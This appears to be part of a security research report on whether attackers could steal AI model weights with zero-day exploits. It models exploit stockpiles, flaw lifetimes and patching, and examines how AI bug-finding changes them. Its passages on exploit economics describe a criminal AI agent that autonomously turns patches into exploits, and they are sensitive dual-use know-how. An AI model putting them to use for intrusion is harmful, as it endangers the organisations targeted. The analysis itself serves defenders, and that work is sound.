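Criminal groups in OC3 can find or buy zero-days for common corporate equipment. They would struggle to buy a multimillion-dollar phone exploit chain, and the brokers who sell those mostly deal with governments. The theft of Trenchant's tools shows that brokers' controls can fail, but a group can't count on such a leak. Criminals' willingness to use an exploit depends on how they expect to make money. CL0P could use one exploit to demand payment from hundreds of companies, while a group that stole weights would have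 one developer to extort, or would need to find a buyer able to run the model. OC3 also includes insiders, who may not need an exploit because they already have access.

The price of an exploit does not seriously limit OC4 operations. States can find zero-days themselves, buy them through contractors, or rent access from a surveillance vendor. If each use of an exploit chain carried a 5 per cent risk of exposure, 100 operations a year would expose five chains on average. Replacing them at $2 million each would cost $10 million, which is the budget of one OC4 operation.

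A state may still hold back its best exploits for military or diplomatic targets. It should become less reluctant to use an exploit elsewhere when a patch is about to block it, because it will soon lose the exploit anyway. Charrier and colleagues have seen a growing number of separate China-linked groups exploit the same flaws around the time they become public. They attribute this to faster development and more sharing. The groups may also have less to lose by using an exploit at that point. If so, an AI developer could face exploits that a state had previously saved for more important targets.

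An OC5 operation can pay for research into the developer's particular equipment, including software that nobody else uses. Whether it does so depends mainly on how important the state considers the weights. A full $1 billion budget is at least five times the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra, so spending it would make sense only if the state couldn't train a comparable model itself or had another strong reason to want that one.

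### Do attackers need zero-days?

Many security professionals would object that attention to zero-days is misplaced. Most intruders use stolen passwords, deceive employees, or exploit flaws that already have patches, because these methods are cheaper. On this view, zero-days matter only for targets that have blocked the easier methods.

RAND's scores give the objection some support. Nevo and colleagues scored social engineering (deceiving people into giving access) at 3 for OC1, 4 for OC2 and 5 for the other classes. Individual zero-days never score higher than social engineering, and for OC3 they score lower, at 4. These scores are for an average technology company, so they suggest that even a state would have little need to use up a zero-day on such a company.

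Data from real intrusions are more mixed. The table brings together three large collections.

| Source | Cases | Began with an exploit | Began with stolen passwords or deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | More than 22,000 breaches, November 2024 to October 2025 | 31% | 13% for credential abuse alone |
| Mandiant | Its investigations in 2025 | 32% | 9% for stolen credentials, or 26% with voice and email phishing |
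| Palo Alto Networks | More than 750 incidents | Not shown separately | 65%, including brute force and insiders |

Verizon's figures come from its annual Data Breach Investigations Report. Exploits overtook stolen credentials as the most common way for attackers to break in for the first time in the report's 19 years, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The exploit share was 20 per cent a year earlier. Credential abuse fell partly because Verizon began to count pretexting (deceiving someone with an invented story) separately, according to Security Point Break (2026).

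Palo Alto Networks' figures are very different. Help Net Security's *One stolen credential is all it takes to compromise everything* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of the company's cases began with phishing, stolen credentials, brute force or insiders. In its *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), Palo Alto Networks says weaknesses in identity systems played a material role in almost 90 per cent of its investigations. Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks each see only their own clients, and they define the categories differently. Adding insiders to Mandiant's figures for passwords and phishing gives 32 per cent, which is the same as Mandiant's share for exploits and about half of Palo Alto Networks' 65 per cent.

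The claim that attackers rarely use exploits is therefore wrong, or at least out of date. But none of these percentages separates zero-days from n-days. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers blame the rise mainly on organisations falling behind with patches, which suggests that n-days account for much of it.

Mandiant has some evidence to the contrary. The three flaws it saw attackers exploit most often in 2025, in software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, had all been zero-days. But attackers kept using the flaws after patches were available, so most of the victims may not have faced a zero-day. Six more groups began exploiting the SAP flaw after its patch came out.

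In *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's findings, Kutscher (2026) reports a mean time to exploit of about minus seven days, which means that the first attack came, on average, a week before the patch. A few very early attacks can produce such an average. For example, the mean of ten flaws would also be minus seven days if attackers first exploited nine of them ten days after the patch and one flaw 160 days before it. Kutscher still attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

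These collections also describe a mixture of attackers, few of whom resemble a state trying to steal model weights. Of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, 41 per cent were financially motivated and only 16 per cent were espionage groups (Google, 2026). Yet Google attributed 15 zero-days to state espionage groups and nine to financially motivated ones. That is roughly four times as many per espionage group, although the two counts don't cover exactly the same groups.

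The objection is right about typical intruders and companies, but it is less reassuring for a leading AI developer, which has good reason to block the easier ways in. RAND's benchmark for SL2 already includes frequent software updates and hardware security keys that make a stolen password much less useful. An attacker who can't get past these measures has more reason to use a zero-day.

Even then, attackers have options besides a zero-day. Mandiant describes criminals who phoned company help desks, impersonated employees, and persuaded staff to reset those employees' passwords and login protections. It also found that criminals bribed employees and contractors for their credentials. RAND's experts scored bribery at 4 for both OC3 and OC4, so a developer with excellent technical security would still have to worry about its own staff.

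### When zero-days become decisive

A zero-day is decisive if the attack would probably fail without it. Zero-days are rarely decisive for any class of attacker against a developer with only basic security, because attackers have easier ways in. They start to matter at OC3 and become decisive at OC4 when the developer patches quickly and protects its logins.

An OC3 group can use a zero-day to get a foothold in such a company, but reaching the weights may take several more exploits. Three at $100,000 each would use 30 per cent of the largest OC3 budget, and the group would need to find exploits that work on the developer's equipment. If the developer detected one of the exploits, the group might not be able to replace it in time.

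The same three exploits would cost an OC4 operation 3 per cent of its budget. The operation could also draw on the state's existing supply and try again after a failure. RAND also rates OC4 above OC3 for bulk access to zero-days. Those ratings are uncertain, but the difference in resources doesn't depend on them.

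## Why does patching not close this route?

A vendor can only patch a flaw it knows about. An attacker who finds a flaw and keeps it secret can often use it for years, even against a company that installs every update on the day of release. Prompt patching stops attackers who depend on public flaws and makes zero-days more expensive to use, but it doesn't keep out a state with a good supply of them.

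### The life of a flaw

A flaw begins when a programmer makes a mistake and the vendor ships it. Someone may then find it in secret and write an exploit. The vendor eventually learns about the flaw when somebody else finds it or a victim catches the exploit in use. The vendor then writes a patch, and the owners of affected machines install it, sometimes years later.

| Interval | Typical length | Who controls it |
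|---|---|---|
| From shipping the flaw to its discovery in secret | Varies widely | The vendor's testers and anyone else searching the code |
| From discovery to a working exploit | About three weeks | The attacker or exploit developer |
| From a working exploit to public knowledge of the flaw | Often five years or more | Other researchers, and victims who notice an attack |
| From the report to a patch | Days to months, occasionally years | The vendor |
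| From the patch to its installation | Hours to never | The owner of the machine |

An AI developer's patching speed affects only the last of these intervals. Suppose an attacker finds a flaw and has an exploit ready 22 days later. The flaw becomes public, and a patch is released, 2,521 days (6.9 years) after the attacker found it. A developer that takes 30 days to install the patch is exposed to the exploit for 2,529 days. One that installs it in a day is exposed for 2,500 days, about 1 per cent less.

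Microsoft's patch against EternalBlue, for example, protected the companies that installed it from WannaCry, but not from the NSA's reported use of the exploit in the years before its release.

### How long secret flaws last

The figures of 22 days and 6.9 years come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), which is still the best public evidence on this question. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private research group they call BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so its exploits are a reasonable stand-in for a state's stockpile.

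The table shows what had happened to the flaws behind these exploits by 1 March 2016.

| Status of the flaw | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Still secret, in a product the vendor maintained | 66 |
| Still secret, in a product the vendor no longer updated | 13 |
| Someone else found it, and the vendor issued a patch or warning | 69 |
| Someone else discussed it publicly, but nobody issued a security warning | 6 |
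| BUSBY made it public | 8 |
| The vendor removed it while revising the code, apparently without noticing it | 21 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

To estimate how long flaws last, Ablon and Bogart used 127 exploits with known discovery dates. Other people had publicly disclosed the flaws behind 63 of them, and the rest were still secret. Averaging only the 63 would have left out many of the longest-lived flaws, so Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

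The median life was 5.07 years, so a flaw had an even chance of staying secret that long. The mean is harder to estimate because it depends on how long the flaws that were still secret when the study ended will stay secret. Ablon and Bogart assumed that a flaw faces the same risk of becoming public at every age, which fitted their data reasonably well, and got a mean of 6.9 years.

These two figures are consistent. If the risk is constant, the share of flaws still secret after *t* years is e^(−t/6.9). That share falls to half after about 4.8 years (6.9 × ln 2), close to the observed median.

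A quarter of the flaws became public within about 1.5 years, while another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. Ablon and Bogart give a range of 5.39 to 8.84 years, which is the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean, though their summary wrongly describes it as the likely life of any given exploit.

The study found no statistically significant predictors of a long life. Flaws in open-source software lasted about as long (6.5 years) as those in closed software (6.9 years). Exploits that work over a network had an estimated mean life of 5.1 years, compared with 7.6 for local exploits, which need some existing access to the machine, but the sample was too small to rule out chance as the cause of this difference. If the difference is real, an exploit for a VPN gateway will on average last somewhat less time than one an intruder uses further inside the network.

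Nine of the exploits used flaws that BUSBY had bought from outsiders. Seven of those flaws became public, after an average of only 1.4 years. Seven cases are too few to prove much, but one would expect a flaw to stay secret for less time when the seller also knows about it.

BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a usable flaw into a working exploit. It finished 71 per cent of its exploits within 31 days, and only 10 per cent took more than 90. An agency that loses an exploit can therefore replace it quickly if it already knows of another suitable flaw.

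### How often other people find the same flaw

Ablon and Bogart also calculated what share of a stockpile other people find and publish in a given period, assuming that the owner regularly discards flaws that have become public. The median was 5.76 per cent for a year and 0.87 per cent for 90 days. When they treated all 14 years as one period, the figure was about 40 per cent.

The yearly figure of 5.76 per cent doesn't fit well with a mean life of 6.9 years. If the risk of a flaw becoming public were constant, then with a mean life of 6.9 years about 13.5 per cent of flaws would become public each year. A yearly rate of 5.76 per cent would imply a mean life of about 17 years.

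Part of the explanation is that 5.76 per cent is the median of yearly results that varied widely, so a few very high ones barely affect it. The calculation also included exploits that the survival analysis left out, such as those whose flaws the vendor had removed while revising code. The 6.9-year figure is better for estimating the size of a stockpile, because it uses the date of each discovery and allows for flaws that were still secret.

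The supplier's records also left out 20 to 30 exploits because of current operations. These were mostly recent and presumably still secret, so including them would probably have raised the estimated life.

Several governments can also know about a flaw that is not public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that Ablon and Bogart measured how often flaws become public, while critics of stockpiling worry more about adversaries who find the same flaws and keep them secret. Nobody outside those governments can directly measure how often that happens.

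Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates of rediscovery. They counted how many reported flaws in products such as Google's Chrome browser and Android phones had more than one independent finder. The overall rate was 12.7 per cent, with 10.8 per cent for Chrome between 2009 and 2017 and 21.9 per cent for Android between 2016 and 2017. In both products, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

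These figures come from their revised version. In the first version, Herr and colleagues also suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. That calculation relied on an estimate of how many flaws the NSA was using, so it is much less certain than the rediscovery rates.

The samples differ in ways that would produce different rates. Many people search popular products for flaws to report, often because the vendor pays rewards, and they are likely to find some of the same ones. BUSBY was looking for flaws it could keep. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private teams look for different kinds of flaws with different methods. For example, software that automatically feeds a program unusual inputs often finds different flaws than a skilled person does by studying the code.

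The two studies also measured different things. The 12.7 per cent is the share of reported flaws that a second person found at all, while the 5.76 per cent is the share of a secret stockpile that becomes public in one year. Over the full 14 years, other people found about 40 per cent of BUSBY's flaws, much more than 12.7 per cent. Vendors also patch reported flaws, which leaves a second researcher little time to find them in the current version.

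BUSBY's figures are probably the better guide to a state's carefully chosen exploits, while the rates for Chrome and Android may be closer for flaws that criminals buy or find in common products. These figures all predate AI bug-finding, which could make rediscovery much more common.

### How many zero-days an attacker can hold

A simple formula connects the life of a flaw to the size of a stockpile:

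zero-days held = number acquired per year × average life in years

Once a stockpile loses as many flaws each year as it gains, its size equals the number acquired each year multiplied by their average life. An agency that acquires ten flaws a year, with an average life of 6.9 years, will hold 69. If the average life were one year, it would hold only ten. The next table uses other average lives from Ablon and Bogart's study.

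| Average life | Basis | Held when acquiring ten a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Assumed for comparison | 10 |
| 1.4 years | Flaws BUSBY bought that later became public | 14 |
| 5.4 years | Low end of the range for the mean | 54 |
| 6.9 years | Best estimate of the mean | 69 |
| 8.8 years | High end of the range for the mean | 88 |

A new programme needs time to reach these levels. If each flaw had a constant risk of being lost and an average life of 6.9 years, an agency that started from nothing would hold about 36 after five years.

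The formula doesn't include how fast the AI developer patches. A flaw leaves the stockpile when it stops being secret, which usually happens before the developer has a patch to install. Vendors and researchers can shrink the stockpile by finding flaws sooner, but a single customer can do little to shrink it.

A larger stockpile also makes an attacker more likely to have a zero-day that works on a particular target. Suppose each zero-day has a 5 per cent chance of being useful against a given developer, and these chances are independent. An attacker with two zero-days then has about a 10 per cent chance that at least one works. With ten the chance is 40 per cent, and with 69 it is 97 per cent. Real stockpiles contain several flaws in the same products, so the true chance would be lower, but it would still rise with the number of flaws.

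An agency can keep several flaws in one product as spares. Ablon and Bogart think a few spares may be enough because so few flaws become public in any one year. If an agency holds three flaws in the same VPN gateway and each has a 13.5 per cent chance of becoming public within a year, the chance that all three do is about one in 400, again assuming independence. The developer could patch one immediately and still be exposed to the other two.

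Fixing flaws might eventually make new ones harder to find. In his doctoral dissertation, Ozment found evidence that people were discovering flaws in the OpenBSD operating system at a decreasing rate. But vendors keep adding code, and changes can turn a harmless bug into an exploitable one. BUSBY found a bug that it couldn't exploit in the 32-bit version of one system, but the 64-bit version made the bug exploitable. More than five years passed before the vendor released a patch.

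### When a patch doesn't fix the problem

Even after a vendor learns of a flaw, its customers may have to wait for a patch that works. RAND gives the example of ProxyNotShell, a pair of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server. Microsoft took months to patch them properly, even though attackers were using them on a large scale. One of the attacks was among the largest hacks in British history.

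Some flaws are hard to remove because they come from a basic feature of the design. Spectre, for instance, exploits the way modern processors predict which instructions they will need next and start on them early. Wrong predictions leave traces that can reveal secrets from other programs. Researchers have repeatedly found new attacks of this kind since the first fixes. BREACH exploits websites that compress a page before encrypting it. The compressed page is slightly smaller when it repeats text, so an attacker can insert guesses at a secret and use the page's size to tell which are right. Website owners could prevent the attack only by making their sites less efficient, and many took years to do so.

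Compatibility with old equipment can also keep known flaws exploitable. In a downgrade attack, the attacker makes two computers communicate using an old version of a protocol that has a known flaw. A vendor could remove the old version, but that would cut off customers with older devices. RAND argues that vendors often keep it because those customers would complain immediately, while the security benefit of removing it is less visible.

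A patch may also fix only one of several affected products. Ablon and Bogart describe a flaw in a Microsoft product that let attackers escape from a sandbox, a restricted area meant to contain untrusted code. Another company had reused the flawed code in its own product. Microsoft fixed its version, but the flaw remained secret and exploitable in the other company's product.

Vendors sometimes understate how serious a flaw is. According to Ablon and Bogart, one public notice said that a flaw could only crash a system, but BUSBY had found a way to gain extra privileges with it. A developer that patches the most severe flaws first, as most large organisations must, could leave such a flaw open for longer than it intended.

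Some equipment is hard to update. Firewalls and hypervisors may need to go offline for an update, and updating the drivers on a training cluster may interrupt a long and expensive run. Older devices may get no updates at all, which is why 13 of BUSBY's secret flaws could last indefinitely. Attackers can exploit unpatched flaws for years. The criminals behind the SamSam ransomware broke into computers between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified from 2010 to 2012, and had reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018.

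Updating promptly does protect a developer from some zero-days by luck. Vendors had unknowingly removed the flaws behind 21 of BUSBY's 207 exploits while revising their code. Those exploits no longer worked on current versions but could still work on older ones. The developer can't know which zero-days it has escaped, though, and the new code may contain others.

### How quickly attackers use public flaws

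A patch can show attackers where the flaw is. They can compare the new version of a program with the old one to see what the vendor changed, then work out how to attack unpatched machines. RAND notes that attackers have often exploited flaws in VPN products such as Fortinet's within days of a patch.

xm4ch1ne's *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026), a personal web page, traces how Mandiant's average time from patch to first attack fell to the minus seven days of 2025. It was 63 days for 2018–19, 44 for 2020, 32 for 2021–22, five for 2023 and minus one for 2024. The same page estimates that organisations take about 48 to 76 days to fix critical flaws in web software. That was roughly fast enough in 2018, but is now far too slow.

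These averages don't show how long a particular company has to install a patch. The first attack may hit only one chosen victim, with most others attacked later. The averages also combine zero-days with n-days, so a larger share of zero-days would lower them even if attackers took as long as before to exploit a published flaw.

A flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software is a clearer example of how quickly attackers can act after disclosure. Administrators use this software to control other computers, so an attacker who takes it over may get access to many important machines. The flaw let anyone who could reach the software run commands on it without logging in. An AI research agent called Hacktron found it in 2026. Help Net Security, reporting on Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), says one group exploited the flaw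 within four days of its public disclosure and five more did so within seven. The attackers gained extra privileges, stole data and installed malware.

Fast patching would have made a substantial difference here. If a patch was available on the day of disclosure, a company that installs updates every 30 days would have about a 13 per cent chance of installing it within four days. A weekly schedule would raise the chance to 57 per cent, and a daily one would make installation in that time almost certain.

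Such attacks appear to be becoming more common, based on Google's wider figures. Its analysts recorded 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days rose from an average of eight a month to 11. If these averages come from the same counts, n-days rose faster, from two or three a month to six or seven. The analysts think n-days account for most of the growth, possibly because attackers are using AI to study patches and announcements.

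On the same assumption, zero-days still made up about 88 of the 141 flaws, or 62 per cent. A company that installed every patch immediately would have avoided the attacks on the other 53, and attacks on the 88 after their patches came out, but it would still have been exposed to the 88 before then.

### What patching achieves

Installing patches promptly stops the attacks that cost almost nothing. Ablon and Bogart note that attackers can use known flaws against targets that fall behind on patches, but need zero-days against targets that keep up.

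Patching also makes each use of a zero-day riskier for the attacker. Because many organisations install patches, a single victim who discovers and reports the exploit can make it useless against much of the world.

The stock formula gives a rough estimate of how much heavier use would shrink a stockpile. An average life of 6.9 years corresponds to a yearly risk of about 14.5 per cent (one divided by 6.9). If using exploits more often added a 20 per cent yearly risk of exposure, the average life would fall to about 2.9 years. An agency acquiring ten a year would then hold 29 zero-days instead of 69. It could still break into many networks, but it would have to choose more carefully which ones were worth the risk.

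The table uses RAND's feasibility scores to show which attackers would struggle most if a developer patched promptly. It compares each attacker class's highest score for running unauthorised code before and after removing the attacks that rely on missing patches. The second score still counts attacks that use zero-days or flaws without a complete patch.

| Class | Best score if patches are missing | Best score if all patches are installed | Best remaining method |
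|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 3 | 2 | Partly patched flaws |
| OC2 | 4 | 2 | Partly patched flaws or individual zero-days |
| OC3 | 4 | 4 | Individual zero-days |
| OC4 | 5 | 5 | Individual zero-days |
| OC5 | 5 | 5 | Any of the remaining methods |

This comparison is rough because the experts scored an average technology company and didn't estimate the effect of patching separately. It also leaves out other ways in, such as stolen passwords. But the pattern fits what each class can afford. For a lone professional in OC2, the best chance of success falls from 60–80 per cent to 20–40 per cent. Amateurs also lose most of their usable tools. Patching stops most of their attempts to run code if the developer also deals with flaws that don't yet have a complete patch.

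Patching doesn't change the top score for OC3, but a criminal group that could have used a free tool must now find or buy a zero-day. Some groups will choose an easier victim, but a group that particularly wants the weights, or already has a suitable exploit, may not.

OC4 and OC5 attackers can use zero-days they already hold and replace the ones they lose. RAND's benchmarks call for moderately frequent updates at SL1, frequent updates at SL2 and very frequent updates at SL3. The higher levels keep these requirements, but from SL3 onwards the benchmarks rely increasingly on measures that limit what an attacker can do after getting past a fully patched system.

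## Does AI bug-finding shrink the stockpiles or enlarge them?

AI bug-finding probably shrinks the part of a stockpile that lies in heavily scanned software, such as browsers and major open-source projects, and it may enlarge the rest. Outsiders can't see the stockpiles, so the evidence up to November 2026 doesn't settle which effect is larger. It does suggest that flaws are staying secret for less time, which favours attackers who can keep finding new ones over those who rely on a supply they bought years ago.

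### Three effects on the stock formula

AI can help attackers find more flaws and help defenders find and fix them. When many people search the same code with similar models, they are also more likely to rediscover a flaw that someone already holds in secret.

When someone else finds a stockpiled flaw, the stockpile shrinks only if they report the flaw or are caught using it, so it doesn't shrink when another agency finds the flaw and keeps it secret.

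In the stock formula, the number of flaws acquired each year rises when attackers find more of them, and the flaws' average life falls when more are fixed or rediscovered. The table applies this to an agency that acquires ten flaws a year before AI. The rows other than the pre-AI one are made-up scenarios.

| Scenario | Acquired per year | Average life | Held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 6.9 years | 69 |
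| Attackers find ten times as many | 100 | 6.9 years | 690 |
| Flaws last a tenth as long | 10 | About 8 months | 7 |
| Both of these changes | 100 | About 8 months | 69 |
| Supply triples and average life halves | 30 | About 3.5 years | 104 |

If both numbers change tenfold, the agency still holds 69 flaws, but they are much newer and it has to replace them ten times as fast. If it stopped acquiring flaws for a year, it would have about 16 left, compared with 60 before AI, assuming each flaw faces a constant risk of being lost. The same change would help newcomers, since an agency starting from nothing would hold about 53 flaws after a year, compared with nine at the old rates.

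The average can also hide a shift between products. Suppose the agency gets half its flaws from heavily scanned software and half from obscure products, and scanning cuts the average life of a flaw tenfold, but only in the heavily scanned software. The stockpile falls from 69 flaws to 38, about 35 of them in obscure products. If the agency then moves all its searching to obscure products and finds flaws there just as easily, it will eventually hold 69 again.

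### The half-day argument

In *Introducing the Half-Day*, published by the New York security firm Margin Research, d'Antoine (2026) argues in detail that AI bug-finding shrinks the stockpiles. A half-day is a flaw unknown to the vendor, in software that AI models search so heavily that a buyer must assume the flaw won't last. It is technically a zero-day, but d'Antoine describes it as "halfway to n" before anyone has found it.

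She points out that many of the best exploit developers now work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where they help train models to find flaws. The natural targets for this training are the popular products these developers know best, which are also the ones exploit buyers most want to attack. A buyer used to pay for reasonable confidence that only it and the seller knew about a flaw, but that confidence is harder to justify when the software is heavily scanned.

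D'Antoine expects this to make a risky trade riskier. Some customers may stop buying because they think their own models can produce all the exploits they need. Others may pay for an exploit and discover that they already have several like it, or that a rival has the same one. A researcher who uses another company's model to find a flaw may also reveal the flaw to that company. D'Antoine still thinks half-days are worth something, because vendors can be slow to patch and sometimes never do. But she expects the market to swing quickly between glut and shortage.

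A contributor to a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), an open-source security project, worried that companies running AI services may train later models on their users' prompts, which could make a secret flaw easier for the next user to find. This is speculative, and an attacker can avoid the risk by running a model on their own machines.

The half-day argument is convincing that the average life of a flaw in heavily scanned software has become shorter. But the argument rests on incentives, so it can't show how much shorter. Measuring that would take records like the ones Ablon and Bogart used, for flaws found since AI tools became good at finding them.

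### Are people finding the same flaws more often?

The best evidence for faster rediscovery is a change in Anthropic's policy. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and other flaws after 45 days, starting with reports it sends in January 2027. The company wrote that its old policy had assumed "independent rediscovery of the same bug was unlikely", and that this is no longer true. It says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve.

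The claim is credible because Anthropic can observe rediscovery directly, and makes the claim even though the shorter deadlines will strain its relations with software maintainers. But Help Net Security reports no figure for how often rediscovery happens, so the claim can't be used in the formula. The claim also concerns flaws that models find, whereas a state's team may hold more unusual ones that it found by studying a product for months.

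Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the company's public ledger as a repeat of another of its own findings, so duplicates are not evidence that outsiders rediscovered the flaws. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity reports that duplicates rose from two in September 2026 to 1,670 in November, and takes this as confirmation that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. The repeats make up about 23 per cent of the ledger's 7,349 entries, which fits the idea that similar models find similar bugs, but they could also be the result of careless record-keeping.

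In at least one case, defenders used AI to deprive attackers of a flaw. Google announced in July 2025 that Big Sleep, its AI agent for finding flaws, had found one in the SQLite database software that only attackers had known about. Google's analysts had already seen signs that someone was preparing to use a zero-day, so they had a clue about what to search for, which defenders usually don't have.

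### How much have defenders found and fixed?

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give organisations that maintain important software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic was also using the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

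The table compares the number of flaws found or reported with the number fixed. The May figures for open-source software come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and the November figures from Anthropic (2026). The last row combines figures from CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*.

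| Programme | Found or reported | Known fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, in Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 | 100% |
| Anthropic's reports to open-source projects, to 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic's reports to open-source projects, to 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| 33 Glasswing organisations and Anthropic, April to October 2026 | About 134,500 | More than 9,300 patches | About 7% |

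The share in the last row is very rough, because one patch can fix several flaws and a cloud company can fix its own service without releasing a patch. The partners' figures come from a survey that stopped in July, and Anthropic thinks the real number of flaws is at least five times higher. Anthropic also has an interest in its model looking useful. Google's published counts for Big Sleep are older and much smaller, starting with 20 flaws in August 2025.

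Open-source maintainers seem to fix the worst flaws first. By 22 May they had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported (14 per cent), but only about 2 per cent of the rest. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure leaves out the slowest cases if it covers only flaws that had already been patched.

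Garrity, whose post for VulnCheck sharply criticizes the project, counted 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger. The company's headline count is 629, and it isn't clear why the two differ so much. Even if the higher count is right, almost nine in ten reported flaws have no known patch.

Some reports are also about harmless bugs. Anthropic now sends findings straight to maintainers through a free service called OSS Scanner. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of the 34 published reports on their software. They decided 19 weren't vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. Outside security firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic, but that figure counts any real bug, including ones a maintainer doesn't think are worth fixing.

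None of these counts measures how many flaws governments have lost from their stockpiles. That loss depends on the share of a product's flaws that defenders fix. If a browser had 1,000 exploitable flaws and defenders fixed 271 at random, an agency holding ten of the 1,000 would lose about three. Nobody knows the total for Firefox or any other large program, and an agency's flaws may be harder to find than most.

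Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws he could attribute to Anthropic, and he doubts that the rest are much use to them. This is weak evidence, because a flaw that is nearly useless after a patch could have been very useful to an attacker before anyone reported it, and a spy agency's earlier use of it may never come to light.

### What attackers have done with AI

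In May 2026 Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A criminal group planned to use the exploit against many targets at once, and Google thinks it may have prevented the attack by finding the exploit first.

The exploit worked on a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*. It let an attacker who had a valid username and password get past the second login check. The flaw was a logic error. A developer had written in an assumption about whom to trust that contradicted the program's login rules. Google's analysts attributed the exploit to AI because the script had textbook-style code, tutorial-style comments, and an invented severity score.

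Those clues are good evidence that AI helped write the script, but they don't show whether AI also found the flaw. The exploit was much weaker than one that lets an attacker run code on a machine without needing a password, but it would make stolen passwords useful again at companies that rely on a second check at login.

Google's next major finding was about patched flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, covers attackers who let AI systems carry out whole stages of an intrusion. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes one such system, exploit_agent, which Google's analysts found on an exposed server. The agent compares versions of popular web applications to find the flaw that a patch fixed, then writes an exploit and runs it, with no human involved. The server also held data stolen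 from victims. Its operator wrote comments in Russian and seemed interested in French media and education websites.

Attackers had used AI in a similar way in August, against the print-management software PaperCut. They combined two flaws to run code without logging in. According to Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026), within four days of the flaws' disclosure they had used AI to develop and test an exploit and choose targets, and had probably attacked on a large scale.

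Both cases make slow patching more dangerous, but they don't add to a stockpile of zero-days. An attacker could adapt the same tools to search for new flaws, though the search would be harder without a patch to show where to look. Google's analysts found that the tools leave behind traffic and traces of code that make them easier to detect. That would be a serious drawback for a spy agency trying to copy an AI developer's weights unnoticed. The analysts expect the tools to become stealthier, and they found evidence that one China-linked group was building its own.

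### A backlog that someone could steal

Defenders now find flaws much faster than they can fix them, so they have to keep lists of unfixed flaws. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 4,458 flaws with no known patch. Outside firms had confirmed up to about 4,100 others that hadn't yet gone to maintainers, though some of these were duplicates or already known.

An unreported list like this is a stockpile, even though its owner intends to give it away. It is far larger than public estimates of the US government's stockpile, which run to a few dozen flaws, but most of its entries are probably much less useful. They are all in open-source software, and many may be too minor to exploit or have no working exploit. A thief could still pick out the best few hundred, perhaps with AI, and have weeks or months to use them.

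Attackers have stolen lists of non-public bugs before. Mozilla disclosed in 2015 that an intruder had read about 185 non-public bugs in its tracking system, including 53 severe vulnerabilities, and had probably used one against Firefox users. Anthropic publishes only a cryptographic hash of each unreported finding, the method Miller suggested for sellers, so the public ledger doesn't reveal the flaws. The full descriptions must still be stored somewhere, and review firms and maintainers hold some of them too.

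The weights of a model that is good at finding software flaws could be worth even more to an attacker than a list of the flaws it has found. With the weights, the attacker could search any software without the developer's restrictions and find new flaws as old ones were patched. The attacker could then use those flaws to make the next theft easier.

### What the 2026 figures can show

| Measurement | Change | What it leaves out |
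|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed per month | 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August | Flaws that cloud companies fix without announcing them |
| High-risk flaws disclosed per month | 131 in January 2026 to 350 in August | Whether anyone already held them in secret |
| Zero-days that attackers exploited per month | Average of 8 in 2025 to 11 in January to August 2026 | Uses that nobody detected, and exploits still in reserve |
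| Prices on criminal forums | Steady | What governments and brokers pay |

The rise in disclosures is good evidence that people are finding and reporting more flaws. AI is a likely cause, but public records have no standard label for flaws that AI found. Help Net Security reports that, among flaws Google's analysts think AI found, half let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 per cent of the others. The analysts attribute much of the difference to researchers pointing AI at important targets, so the gap doesn't prove that AI is naturally better at finding serious flaws.

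An unusual August raised the average to 11 zero-days a month. Attackers exploited 22 that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). The average for the other seven months must therefore have been between nine and ten, barely more than in 2025. August could be the start of a steeper rise or just a busy month. Google's analysts warned that attackers' campaigns and vendors' release schedules can easily move the monthly numbers, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026).

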